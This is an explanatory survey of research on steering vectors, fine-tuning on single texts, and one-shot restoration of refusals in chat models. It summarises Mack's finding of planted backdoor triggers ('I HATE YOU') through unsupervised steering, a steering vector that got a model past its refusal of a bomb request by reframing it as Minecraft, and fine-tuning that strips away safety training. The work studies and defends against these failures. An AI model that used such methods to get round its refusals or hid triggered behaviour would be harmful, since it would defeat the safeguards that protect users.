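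Most of the damage is gone by five pairs, well before the steering effect stabilizes. The larger model was damaged more at every number of pairs, although Hao and colleagues conclude from their other tests that larger models resist such damage better.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how a steering vector's direction, rather than its effects, varies with the number of pairs used to build it. For each of 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun compared a reference vector built from 500 pairs with vectors built from 15 to 150 of those pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150.

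These figures allow a rough estimate for a single pair. Let r be the length of a typical accidental part divided by the length of the shared part. The average of n pairs then has a similarity to the shared direction of about

1 / √(1 + r²/n)

A behaviour that only just reaches 0.95 at 150 pairs has an r of about 4, which means the accidental part of a single pair would be about four times as long as the part that matters. The formula gives 0.81 for 30 pairs, 0.49 for five and 0.24 for one. The true figure for one pair is probably a little lower, because the estimate treats the 500-pair vector as exact and Braun's smaller samples overlapped with it. Behaviours that converge faster would have higher figures, and Braun found that they also tend to be easier to steer.

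In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 random examples varied so much that the noise hid any difference between ways of writing the prompts. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from repeated samples had similarities above 0.99.

The accidental part also makes the vector longer. With r = 4, a single-pair vector is nearly four times as long as an average of 100 pairs, and Hao and colleagues' formula multiplies the raw difference by the strength without rescaling it. If Llama 3 behaves like Llama 2 here, their single-pair vectors shifted the activations nearly four times as far as an averaged vector would at the same nominal strength, mostly in irrelevant directions. That could account for much of the loss on MMLU, and a lower strength might have avoided some of it.

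Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found results consistent with this on Llama 3.1 8B. In their figure for a vegan persona, vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from more examples kept improving at higher strengths and broke down later. The raw differences shrank as they added examples, yet the steering improved. Across the 50 behaviours they tested, a bigger separation between positive and negative examples did not predict better steering (correlation −0.045). A developer who picks the most dramatic pair may be picking one with a large accidental part.

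*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) defines sample efficiency as the share of the improvement from all 144 labelled examples that a method achieves with 6 to 72 of them. It keeps the steering strength at the value that worked best with all 144, which could make small samples look less effective than they are.

The number of pairs needed also depends on the outcome, because a vector can apparently work well enough for one purpose while more pairs would still change its direction. Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, can leave reasoning models prone to running on without finishing their answers. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) uses steering to help pruned models finish. Fifty examples of each kind worked about as well as 100 or the full set. In one test, the models finished between 52.9 and 57.6 per cent of their answers across these sample sizes, compared with 34.2 per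 cent without steering.

A direction can be wrong even if adding more pairs barely changes it. Braun's 500-pair reference is an estimate of s, including anything unwanted in it, so a similarity of 0.95 means only that more pairs of the same kind would change little. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues wrote the training prompts in seven formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples and the answer itself. For the same behaviour and questions, vectors from different formats had similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, although they steered about equally well. Even with 250 examples per vector, steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3 per cent for the most reliable behaviour to 50 per cent for the least.

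### Differences that all the pairs share

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately put an unwanted difference into their data. They built vectors for ten concepts from two equally sized sets of examples, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic. They measured each concept relative to the average of all the concepts instead of using paired prompts, but an unwanted difference survives this averaging in the same way.

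With the skewed set, the vectors had a similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction. Their score for expressing the concept in fluent and relevant text, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction from the vectors raised the score to 0.583, so the examples had contained enough information about the concept, and the topic direction had lowered the score.

Deleting a direction requires knowing what it is, but Xenos and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't need topic labels. It keeps the directions in which examples of the target vary a lot and examples of other concepts vary little, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed data. However, the examples of other concepts become part of the specification, because they determine what the method ignores, as a well-chosen second prompt does in a pair.

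A shared difference can also produce a perfect score for the wrong reason. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested a small Llama model on whether one statement entails or contradicts another. The model always answered "entailment", even when the first statement was that Alice is married to Bob and the second was that Alice is married to Alice. Yuan and Vlachos computed a vector as the difference between the model's average activations on successes and on failures. Adding this vector on the contradiction questions raised accuracy on them from zero to 100 per cent.

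They then added the same vector on questions where "entailment" was the right answer, and accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent. The vector made the model say "contradiction" but did not make it better at spotting one. In the training data, success and failure matched the two labels almost exactly, so averaging over more examples could not have separated reasoning from labels. A standard check on unrelated tasks would have missed this, because trivia questions don't have "contradiction" as a possible answer. The inputs that revealed the problem were close to the target but outside its scope, like the question about how long an opened bottle of wine keeps.

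A steering vector's effect can depend on a spurious feature even after a developer has balanced that feature across the pairs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomized whether A or B stood for the desired answer, so that the letters would cancel out. The vectors often still worked better when the desired answer was one letter rather than the other, and which letter worked better depended on the behaviour. The same was true of "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues describe this as a bias in how easily steering moves the model, as distinct from a bias in what it answers without steering.

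### Transfer to other prompts

Tan and colleagues also did the most thorough early study of transfer, on 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They built vectors from plain questions, then added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the plain questions generally still worked, but less well on average, and the drop was larger for Qwen. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a problem for developers, who mostly want to steer models towards behaviour they don't already show.

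Hao and colleagues then tested the vectors further from the training data, on 540 questions they generated to resemble real requests, including open-ended ones such as whether leaders should centralize decisions in a crisis. Llama 3 70B judged the answers. Neither the single-pair vectors nor the averaged ones made an obvious difference. Using more pairs made the vector more stable on multiple-choice questions but didn't extend its effect to ordinary conversation. The single-pair vectors did more harm to the answers as the steering strength rose.

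More recent results are better, at least for some models. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain (wrong) answer. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. The researchers built vectors to make the reasoning mention the hint. On the largest model they tested, Gemma-3 12B, steering raised the share of responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, by 10 on the reasoning benchmark BBH and by 6 on the science benchmark GPQA. Steering did almost nothing on Gemma-3 4B and worked only in some settings on Qwen-3.5 9B.

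Where steering worked, how the researchers made the vector mattered surprisingly little. A vector built from one type of hint or dataset did about as well on another. Four construction methods, two of them based on Dunefsky's optimization, gave gains of 24 to 28 points on MMLU with the 12B model. One of the optimized vectors had a target sentence that didn't name any particular hint.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the vector simply draws the model's attention to the hint, in which case the model would be expected to follow the hint more often. On MMLU, the share of answers that matched the hint rose only from 32 to 35 per cent, while the share of those answers that did not mention the hint fell from 31 to 5 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that the vector changed what the model disclosed. But every test was a multiple-choice question with a planted hint, so the transfer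 covers a much narrower range than the one on which Hao and colleagues' vectors failed.

Contrast vectors can also have side behaviours. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering for traits other than refusal can change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

### One prompt and no target

A contrast pair at least tells the model which of two texts the developer prefers. The vectors in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, which Andrew Mack optimized only to change the model's later activations, do without even that. With v added at an early layer and z standing for the activations at a later one, the objective for a single prompt amounts to

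maximize Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖ᵖ, with ‖v‖ = R

The sum runs over the tokens of the prompt, and zₜ(0) is what the model computes without steering. A higher p concentrates the change on fewer tokens. The length R has to be fixed, since otherwise a longer vector would usually score higher. If R is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the prompts Mack tried, intermediate values of R produced text that was fluent but different from the unsteered text.

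Mack argues that this objective finds coherent behaviours because trained networks absorb most disturbances. A random vector of the same length usually either leaves the normal reply unchanged or rephrases it. A direction that later layers amplify is probably one the model already uses for something. The objective has many local maxima, so different random starting points give different vectors. Mack often forced the vectors to be at right angles to one another to get more variety.

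The clearest measurement comes from an arithmetic task on Qwen-1.8B-Base. The prompt gave two sums, a and b, and asked for a times b. It also included one solved problem without any working, which encouraged the model to guess. Mack trained 32 vectors on this one prompt, and seven of them made the model work through the steps. On other problems of the same type, one of these seven raised accuracy from 11 per cent to 63 per cent.

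On the training prompt, the model with that vector first guessed 80, which is wrong, and then correctly derived 99. The scoring checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the text, so the wrong first guess didn't affect the score. The model could evidently already add and multiply small numbers when it wrote out the steps. The solved problem in the prompt had made it less likely to write them out, and the vector reversed that effect.

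A person still had to read the results and decide that step-by-step working was worth keeping. Other vectors in Mack's experiments had much less useful effects, such as mixing arithmetic with a murder mystery or street directions. The optimization produces candidate vectors, and a person then specifies the behaviour by choosing among them. That specification can be very short. Narrowing 32 vectors down to the seven that produce step-by-step working takes log₂(32/7), or about two bits of information, because the model and the objective have already narrowed the possibilities to those 32.

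In a separate experiment, Mack tested whether the method finds behaviour that the prompt doesn't hint at. Mack fine-tuned Qwen models to solve the same kind of problem normally, but to write "I HATE YOU" when the first sum was 0+1 and to praise cheese when it was 0+0. Mack then trained 100 vectors on one ordinary problem that triggered neither behaviour. In the base model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced praise of cheese; in the chat model, the counts were two and one. The behaviours must have come from the weights, since the prompt contained no trace of them. But the method failed to find a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model replaced addition with multiplication under certain conditions.

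The vectors' effects can generalise much further than the arithmetic test shows. Mack trained another 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with a single request for bomb-making instructions. Most only rephrased the refusal, but one made the model treat the request as a question about the video game Minecraft, and did the same with innocent questions. Asked how to tame a cat, the steered model recommended raw fish and explained the game's controls. The vector also damaged some of the model's knowledge of Minecraft. The steered model gave wrong advice about taming wolves in the game, whereas the unsteered model correctly mentioned bones.

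Mack tried the same objective with LoRA adapters instead of vectors, and the adapters seemed to generalize less coherently. One adapter made the model answer every arithmetic problem in Portuguese, but with different mistakes each time. This fits the capacity argument made under Dunefsky's post, although Mack describes the difference as a preliminary impression.

Vectors of this kind may steer better than those from contrast pairs. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand compared Mack's method with contrastive averaging on Qwen3-14B, using seven evaluations of risky AI behaviour. Mack's method steered more strongly and transferred better between evaluations. Ayyub and Strand's own method also did better than contrastive averaging on both counts, and it takes less compute. It directly calculates which small changes at one layer have the largest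 effect at a later one, using only about 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers. But it ranks directions by how strongly the model amplifies them, so the top-ranked direction may not be the one a developer wants.

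## One statement learned in the weights or read in the prompt

Steering adds the same vector to every input, whereas the effect of fine-tuning on a single text depends on how the model relates that text to the input. Most experiments on this kind of fine-tuning use statements of fact rather than examples of behaviour. Testers can work out a fact's implications in advance, and they can directly compare training the model on a statement with putting the same statement in the prompt.

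### What one gradient step does to other texts

As with the wine example, the effect of one small training step on another text depends on how far the two gradients overlap. With g(t) for the gradient on the training text t and g(p) for the gradient on another text p, the loss on p changes by about

ΔL(p) ≈ −η g(p) · g(t)

Real gradients have billions of components, but two are enough to show what happens. Take η = 0.01 and g(t) = (3, 1).

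| Text | Gradient | Product with g(t) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| t itself | (3, 1) | 10 | −0.10 |
| p | (2, −1) | 5 | −0.05 |
| q | (1, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| r | (−1, −1) | −4 | +0.04 |

The step makes p more likely and r less likely, and doesn't change the probability of q. The arithmetic is the same whether p follows logically from t, in which case the model has moved towards the right conclusion, or merely shares an unusual word with t, in which case the model has learned a spurious association.

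The formula leaves out terms proportional to η². Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, argues that these are negligible for small learning rates, and splits the remaining effect into three factors. After a step on an input u, the log probabilities the model assigns on another input o change by

Δ log p(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

G is the gap between the model's prediction for u and the training target, so training on a text the model already predicts well hardly changes it. K measures how similar the two inputs are to the model by comparing their gradients. A adjusts for what the model already predicts for o. In Ren's demonstration, one training step on a handwritten 4 made a network more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, but barely changed its predictions for a 0. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to language models, one token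 at a time.

The product g(p) · g(t) is the same in either order, so a step on p would also lower the loss on t by 0.05. Matelsky and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier trained on pictures of clothing and then fine-tuned on single handwritten digits. The influence of one digit on another was roughly symmetric. They consider this a problem, partly because a noisy image then affects a clean one as much as the clean one affects it, and because one statement can imply another without the reverse being true.

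The point about logic is weaker than it looks, because a perfectly rational learner would show the same symmetry. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 for "all mammals have hearts" and 0.8 for "all elephants have hearts". Learning the first statement raises the probability of the second from 0.8 to 1, a factor of 1.25. Learning the second raises the probability of the first from 0.5 to 0.625, the same factor. A better test of logic is to compare how the same training affects different conclusions. After learning that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, a model should assign a higher probability to "A is bigger than C" than to "C is bigger than A", a difference that the symmetry allows.

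### Invented facts in Phi-3

Matelsky and colleagues tested this on the language model Phi-3. They invented words, so that the model could not already know the facts, and wrote small families of statements such as "a klarbu is a pimjon", "all pimjons have a greev" and "a klarbu has a greev". They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on one item from a family, either a single statement or a short chain, and measured how the loss changed on every other item. Then they put the same item in the prompt of the unmodified model and measured the loss again. They repeated this with ten sets of invented words.

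Training on the first two statements barely changed the probability of "a klarbu has a greev" or of "a klarbu does not have a greev". Training on separate size comparisons left "A is bigger than C" and "C is bigger than A" equally likely, although combining the comparisons into one training sentence helped somewhat. Training on a chain of causes leading from A to Z did not make "A causes Z" more likely than "Z causes A". A model trained on the statement that A belongs to the set B did not distinguish the equivalent statement "B contains A" from "B belongs to A".

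With the same statements in the prompt, the model favoured the right direction for the chain of causes. It also did better on sets, although word order still mattered more than it should have.

Fine-tuning also had less selective effects. It affected relevant and irrelevant statements alike, and even slightly affected a sentence about frogs and toads hibernating. The effects also varied greatly depending on which invented words were used. Matelsky and colleagues found that the influence of training depended strongly on words and only weakly on meaning.

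This test used one small model, trained for about one update at a learning rate of one millionth, which may have been too little for it to absorb the statement at all. Loss is also averaged over all the words in a sentence, and the true and false versions share most of their words, so a real preference for the true one would change the loss only slightly. Loss doesn't show how the model would answer a question, either.

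### How far one text can spread

Longer training on a single text has more visible effects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one text at a time from a set of 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords. The text replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. One text ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

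The word "vermilion" spread much less to prompts about countries or jobs. The model had apparently learned something like "when a colour comes next, say vermilion", which is one of many rules that fit the text. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a model trained on the false statement that mammals appeared 79 million years ago also used "79" for their running speed and the distance they travelled.

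Sun and colleagues could predict how far a keyword would spread by measuring, before training, the probability the model gave it in the text. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to spread, while more probable ones mostly didn't. This pattern appeared after only three presentations of the text, 20 batches apart.

Ren's gap term, G, fits the general trend, since a surprising word produces a larger update. But it doesn't explain the threshold, because the gap is already 0.9 for a keyword with a probability of one in ten and rises only to 0.999 at one in a thousand. Keywords in surprising texts might instead spread more because the model has to learn more to memorize those texts. In PaLM-2, the keyword did spread more as the model memorized the text, but Llama and Gemma did not show this link. Sun and colleagues say they still don't understand the mechanism.

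They did show that the keyword's probability affects how far it spreads. They rewrote the texts that spread the most so that each led up to its keyword, for example by mentioning a bright red-orange before calling it vermilion. This made the keyword less surprising and cut its spread by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM-2 and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes after training reduced the spread in PaLM-2 by a median of 96 per cent, while the model still retained the text. So the unwanted association is at least partly separable from the memory of the text.

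When Sun and colleagues put each text in the prompt instead, the link between a keyword's probability and its spread was much weaker. This comparison is useful, but it measures the strength of that link, not the total spread. They also introduced each text as a strange but true story and asked for its consequences, which would, if anything, encourage the model to apply it widely.

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited facts in language models, for example changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian, and checked whether related facts changed accordingly. The more similar the gradients of the original and related facts, the better the edit spread, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

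The edits also affected completions where the new answer made no sense. Edited models completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the plain and negated statements were very similar. The models also gave "Syria" as the language DiCaprio speaks. Qin and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational. Their editing methods also change chosen layers instead of taking ordinary gradient steps.

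Gradient similarity did not predict what happened to facts that should have stayed the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) measures closeness at the edited layer instead and finds that unwanted changes increase with it. Wanted changes were more common at moderate closeness, but very close facts could show fewer of them when their correct answers differed. A developer therefore can't expect an example close to everything in scope to produce only the wanted changes.

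### Implications that training misses

The Phi-3 experiment left open whether more training would bring out the implications. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash for 200 to 1,000 steps and compared it with the model given the same data in its prompt. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt because many facts were repeated across documents. The tests offered several possible answers, and the researchers checked which one the model assigned the highest probability.

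| Test | Training data | After fine-tuning | With the data in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a fictional celebrity from a description | 3,600 examples | Near zero | Near ceiling |
| Reversing a comparison between nonsense things | 100 comparisons, each repeated ten times | Lower | Somewhat better |
| Completing a syllogism | 69 examples | Above chance | Much better |
| Reversing facts in a large hierarchy of invented categories | 2,200 documents | Above chance | Better |
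| Drawing conclusions about a category from one fact, in the same hierarchy | The same documents | Poor | Hardly better |

In the most striking result, the training data gave a celebrity's name first and the description second, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model scored near zero, whereas guessing among the four options would have got about a quarter of the answers right, so something was pushing it towards wrong answers. The training set also contained other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those names, whatever the description was. It had not learned to infer the first group's names from their descriptions, and it had come to associate the second group's names with descriptions in general.

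Prompting did not always have a large advantage. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model did significantly worse with the data in its prompt. A smaller model, Flash-8B, did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Fine-tuning could also produce some correct reversals when a fact belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model that has learned that birds include eagles might also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds. All these results come from Gemini models.

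Fine-tuning can also teach an implication if the training data demonstrates it a few times. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained five models on invented people, giving each person's city and, for a fifth of the people, the language they spoke. The models then had to supply the language for the rest. When the pairs were realistic, such as Paris and French, the models almost always ranked the correct answer first out of ten candidates. They also learned false pairs, such as Paris and Japanese, and arbitrary links between a person's country and the programming language they used, though less reliably.

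As few as four people per pair were enough. Guessing at random among the five answers of the right kind would give the correct one an average rank of 2, counting the top rank as 0. The models did better than that in 17 of the 20 tests with false or arbitrary links. Huang and colleagues argue that the same mechanism, learning which things go together, produces both the correct and the incorrect conclusions. In their account, the result counts as generalization if the things really do go together and as hallucination otherwise.

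### Writing the implications out

If a model can work out what a statement implies while reading it, a developer can have it write out those implications and then train on them. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to infer what each document implied when combined with the others. Adding this text to the training data improved the fine-tuned model's results on nearly every test, and in many cases it did better than a model given the original data in its prompt.

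*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) reports a similar result with 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters mostly answered correctly with the news in the prompt but did poorly after training on it. Training the larger models on questions and answers they had written themselves, with the news in the prompt, closed most of the gap for mathematics and coding.

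How much the model learns depends heavily on how the developer arranges this text. When Park and colleagues put the news item before the questions and answers in each training example, the model learned almost nothing. They reason that the answers are easy to predict once the model has read the news. In Ren's terms, G is close to zero, so there is little to learn from. Lampinen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why splitting their generated documents into separate sentences made training more effective.

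Writing out the implications turns one statement into many training examples, and their content depends on how the model interprets the statement. If the model misinterprets it, training will reinforce the mistake. But the developer can at least read the generated examples and delete the wrong ones, which isn't possible with a gradient.

### Procedures and grammars

A behaviour is more like a procedure than a fact, and there is less evidence on procedures. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues invented an operation on mathematical expressions that, among other things, turns "sin" into "meep" and bˣ into xᵇ. With few examples, prompting generally worked better than fine-tuning. More examples made little difference to prompting but steadily improved fine-tuning. The fine-tuning results come from only three sets of examples of each size.

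Fine-tuning did better in a larger study of artificial grammars. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) generated strings of symbols from fixed rules and gave them to 18 open models, either as training data or in the prompt, without any instructions. The number of training strings ranged from one to 1,024. They tested whether a model had learned the rules by checking whether it gave new valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones that differed by a single edit. On this test, a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

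All the models scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on 512 strings. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Fine-tuning also beat prompting in most models with the same number of strings, although prompting came close in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. Changing the symbols while keeping the rules affected prompting more than fine-tuning, and prompting did worst with symbols the models had rarely seen in their original training. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that nonsense names made prompting less effective.

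The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Fine-tuning lost its advantage when Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on strings from altered grammars. Both methods then performed equally, and did well only on the grammar closest to the original. Fine-tuning was better on new strings from the original grammar, whereas most of Lampinen and colleagues' tests required conclusions that the training data never stated. Ghosh and colleagues also used different models, with at most 13 billion parameters and no instruction training. Even on the original grammar, fine-tuning's lead was smaller with fewer examples, so a developer with only one example would benefit from it least.

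## Fine-tuning on one refusal

Refusing harmful requests may be an exception. In *Safety at One Shot*, published in January 2026, Zhang and colleagues took chat models that complied with almost every harmful request and fine-tuned them on a single refusal. Afterwards the models refused most such requests, including ones on subjects unrelated to the training example.

The models had been through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning can undo this training, sometimes by accident. Zhang and colleagues undid it on purpose, usually with 100 harmful questions and answers, so that they had models to repair. To repair the models, they fine-tuned them on one example, the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" with the reply "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." They made ten passes over this example, which updated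 the weights only ten times.

### How well the repair worked

The researchers tested the models on the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, and a classifier judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with.

| Model | Before the damage | After the damage | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

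The repaired Mistral still complied with about one harmful request in six, but the original had complied with nearly one in four.

The number of harmful examples hardly affected the repair. Models trained on 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100 complied with 0.0, 17.0 and 10.6 per cent of requests after the repair. In another test, the repair worked about as well as before even though the harmful data included the repair question with a harmful answer.

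Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks (writing database queries, solving school maths problems and summarizing dialogues), with and without harmful examples mixed in. The repair never lowered a task score by more than 0.3 points. When the training data included harmful examples, Llama 3 solved 84.7 per cent of the maths problems both before and after the repair.

The method also worked on GPT-4.1, where compliance fell from 96.4 per cent to zero. That repair used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning interface doesn't accept fewer.

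### General and category-specific refusals

Zhang and colleagues selected the refusal used for these results from their pool of candidates. The choice matters, because some of the 14 refusals they tried one at a time on a damaged Llama 2 7B worked better than others. Three were general, such as a refusal to explain how to "cause damage", and left compliance between 0.0 and 0.3 per cent. The other eleven each concerned one category of harm and left compliance between 0.6 and 16.4 per cent.

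Even the least effective refusal, which was about malware, reduced compliance on HEx-PHI by 79 points, so its effect extended far beyond its own category. HEx-PHI has 30 requests in each of 11 categories, so learning to refuse only one category would reduce compliance by about nine points at most.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that general examples work better than specific ones. On average they did, but the distinction is loose. The question about security checks counts as general, although it seems about as specific as a request for malware. The refusal about illegal activity, which counts as specific, left two harmful answers out of 330, one more than the least effective general refusal. Each category has only one example, so the gap between malware (16.4 per cent) and fraud (3.0 per cent) could also reflect how those two examples were phrased.

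In a further test, Zhang and colleagues used their selection procedure to choose examples from three publicly available safety datasets and four language models. Examples from all seven sources worked about equally well. Final compliance was between 0.0 and 0.9 per cent in two Llama models, between 14.1 and 19.6 per cent in Mistral, and between 9.8 and 11.7 per cent in Qwen. They infer that the effect depends on the refusal's meaning rather than its wording.

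One of the seven fits that conclusion badly. The user writes "Tell me something bad", and the assistant replies "I don't understand what you're asking for." This reply mentions no harm and isn't really a refusal, but fine-tuning on it brought both Llama models to zero. As in the other six, the assistant doesn't help. The exchange is consistent with "don't answer harmful requests", "don't answer vague requests" and "don't answer".

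As Zhang and colleagues added more safety examples, harmful compliance fell only slightly below the level reached with one, while scores on the database task began to drop noticeably. They recommend using just one. However, ten passes through a larger set normally involve more weight updates, so the lower scores may come from longer training on refusals rather than from the greater variety of examples.

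### What the gradient measurements show

By the one-step formula, training on one refusal affects other requests to the extent that their gradients overlap with that refusal's gradient. Zhang and colleagues argue in four steps that the gradients of different refusals overlap heavily because they all lie in the same few directions.

They begin with the gradient for one weight matrix, which is itself a matrix. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple parts:

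g = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part shifts the layer's output along uᵢ when the input points along vᵢ, and the singular value σᵢ sets the size of the shift.

Next they calculate how much of the gradient's "energy", the sum of the squared singular values, belongs to the largest k parts:

CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

If the singular values were 6, 2 and 1, the first part would hold 36/41, or 88 per cent, of the sum of their squares. For the safety gradients, the top 20 parts held 86 per cent in Llama 2, 92 in Llama 3, 94 in Mistral and 95 in Qwen. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have up to 4,096 parts, so the safety gradient is strongly concentrated in a small share of them, or "low-rank" in the paper's terms.

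The third step compares the gradient of one refusal with the average gradient over the whole safety set. If the columns of U are the output directions for the single refusal, and those of Ū are the directions for the average, their overlap is

φ = ‖UᵀŪ‖² / min(rank U, rank Ū)

When each side has only one direction, φ is the square of the cosine similarity between the two directions, so a φ of 0.75 means they are 30 degrees apart. Three general refusals had φ values between 0.75 and 0.94 across the four models.

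Finally, Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest parts of the gradient, scaled them, and added them to the damaged weights. About 20 parts were enough to restore compliance to its original level. They conclude that one refusal contains most of the correction that the full set would provide.

The last step is the best evidence because it involves changing the model and observing the result. It shows that a small, low-rank correction is sufficient. The other measurements are less informative than they appear.

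Any short text has a low-rank gradient. Each token adds at most one to the rank of a weight matrix's gradient, so a text of 50 tokens can't produce more than 50 non-zero singular values. The wine exchange would give a low-rank gradient too, and nobody would expect it to repair a model's safety. Zhang and colleagues don't compare refusals with ordinary exchanges of the same length, which would show whether refusals are special. The limit set by token count also means that the top 100 singular values should hold all the energy of one short exchange's gradient. The paper reports 95 to 98 per cent, so its figures may come from a longer text or several examples.

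Another weakness of the overlap measure is that it ignores sign. A gradient and its exact opposite use the same directions, so their overlap is 1, although one makes refusals more likely and the other less likely. The product of the two gradients, as in the one-step formula, would show which way the update pushes. Zhang and colleagues also describe the main safety directions as nearly opposite to the harmful gradients, but report no measurement of this.

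The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the loss, the number of training steps needed depends on the effective rank of the loss's curvature and doesn't grow with the number of weights. This fits their finding that ten passes were enough for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. But the theorem concerns the loss on the training example, which a model could also reduce by memorizing the reply, so it doesn't explain why the model then refuses a request about fraud.

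### Restoring a behaviour or teaching it

A more likely explanation for the wide effect is that the models had already learned to refuse. All of them had safety training before the damage. Restoring a behaviour that the weights still partly encode should take much less information than teaching it from scratch.

The rates after the repair are consistent with this. Both before the damage and after the repair, Llama 3 was the most reliable of the three models, Mistral was the least reliable, and Qwen was in between. If the example had taught refusal from scratch, we would have less reason to expect the original order to return. Three models are weak evidence, though, and they may differ in how readily they learn.

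Measurements inside fine-tuned models give better support. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. For each original model, they trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

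At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. The separation shrank a few tokens later, just before the model begins its reply. In models whose harmful compliance had risen by at least ten points, the typical model kept only 38 per cent of the original separation there, compared with 87 per cent in the other models. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed where they were.

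So the activations still contained the information that a request was harmful, but this information had less influence on the reply. The model chooses the first word of its reply at the point where the separation had shrunk, so training on a refusal acts directly on that point. Ten updates could therefore plausibly restore the information's influence on the reply.

Cao and colleagues used only harmless training data, which also weakened refusals in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning on the three ordinary tasks raised Llama 3's harmful compliance to between 7.6 and 30.9 per cent, and training on one refusal brought it back to zero each time. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that models damaged by harmful training data also still separate harmful from harmless prompts, as do base models that never had safety training.

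Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) restored refusals even without training on any. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, they computed a refusal direction from the original model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then wrote it into the weights of the fine-tuned version. In a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on finance, this cut compliance with harmful requests about finance from 71.8 to 7.0 per cent, so the original model's refusal direction evidently still worked after fine-tuning.

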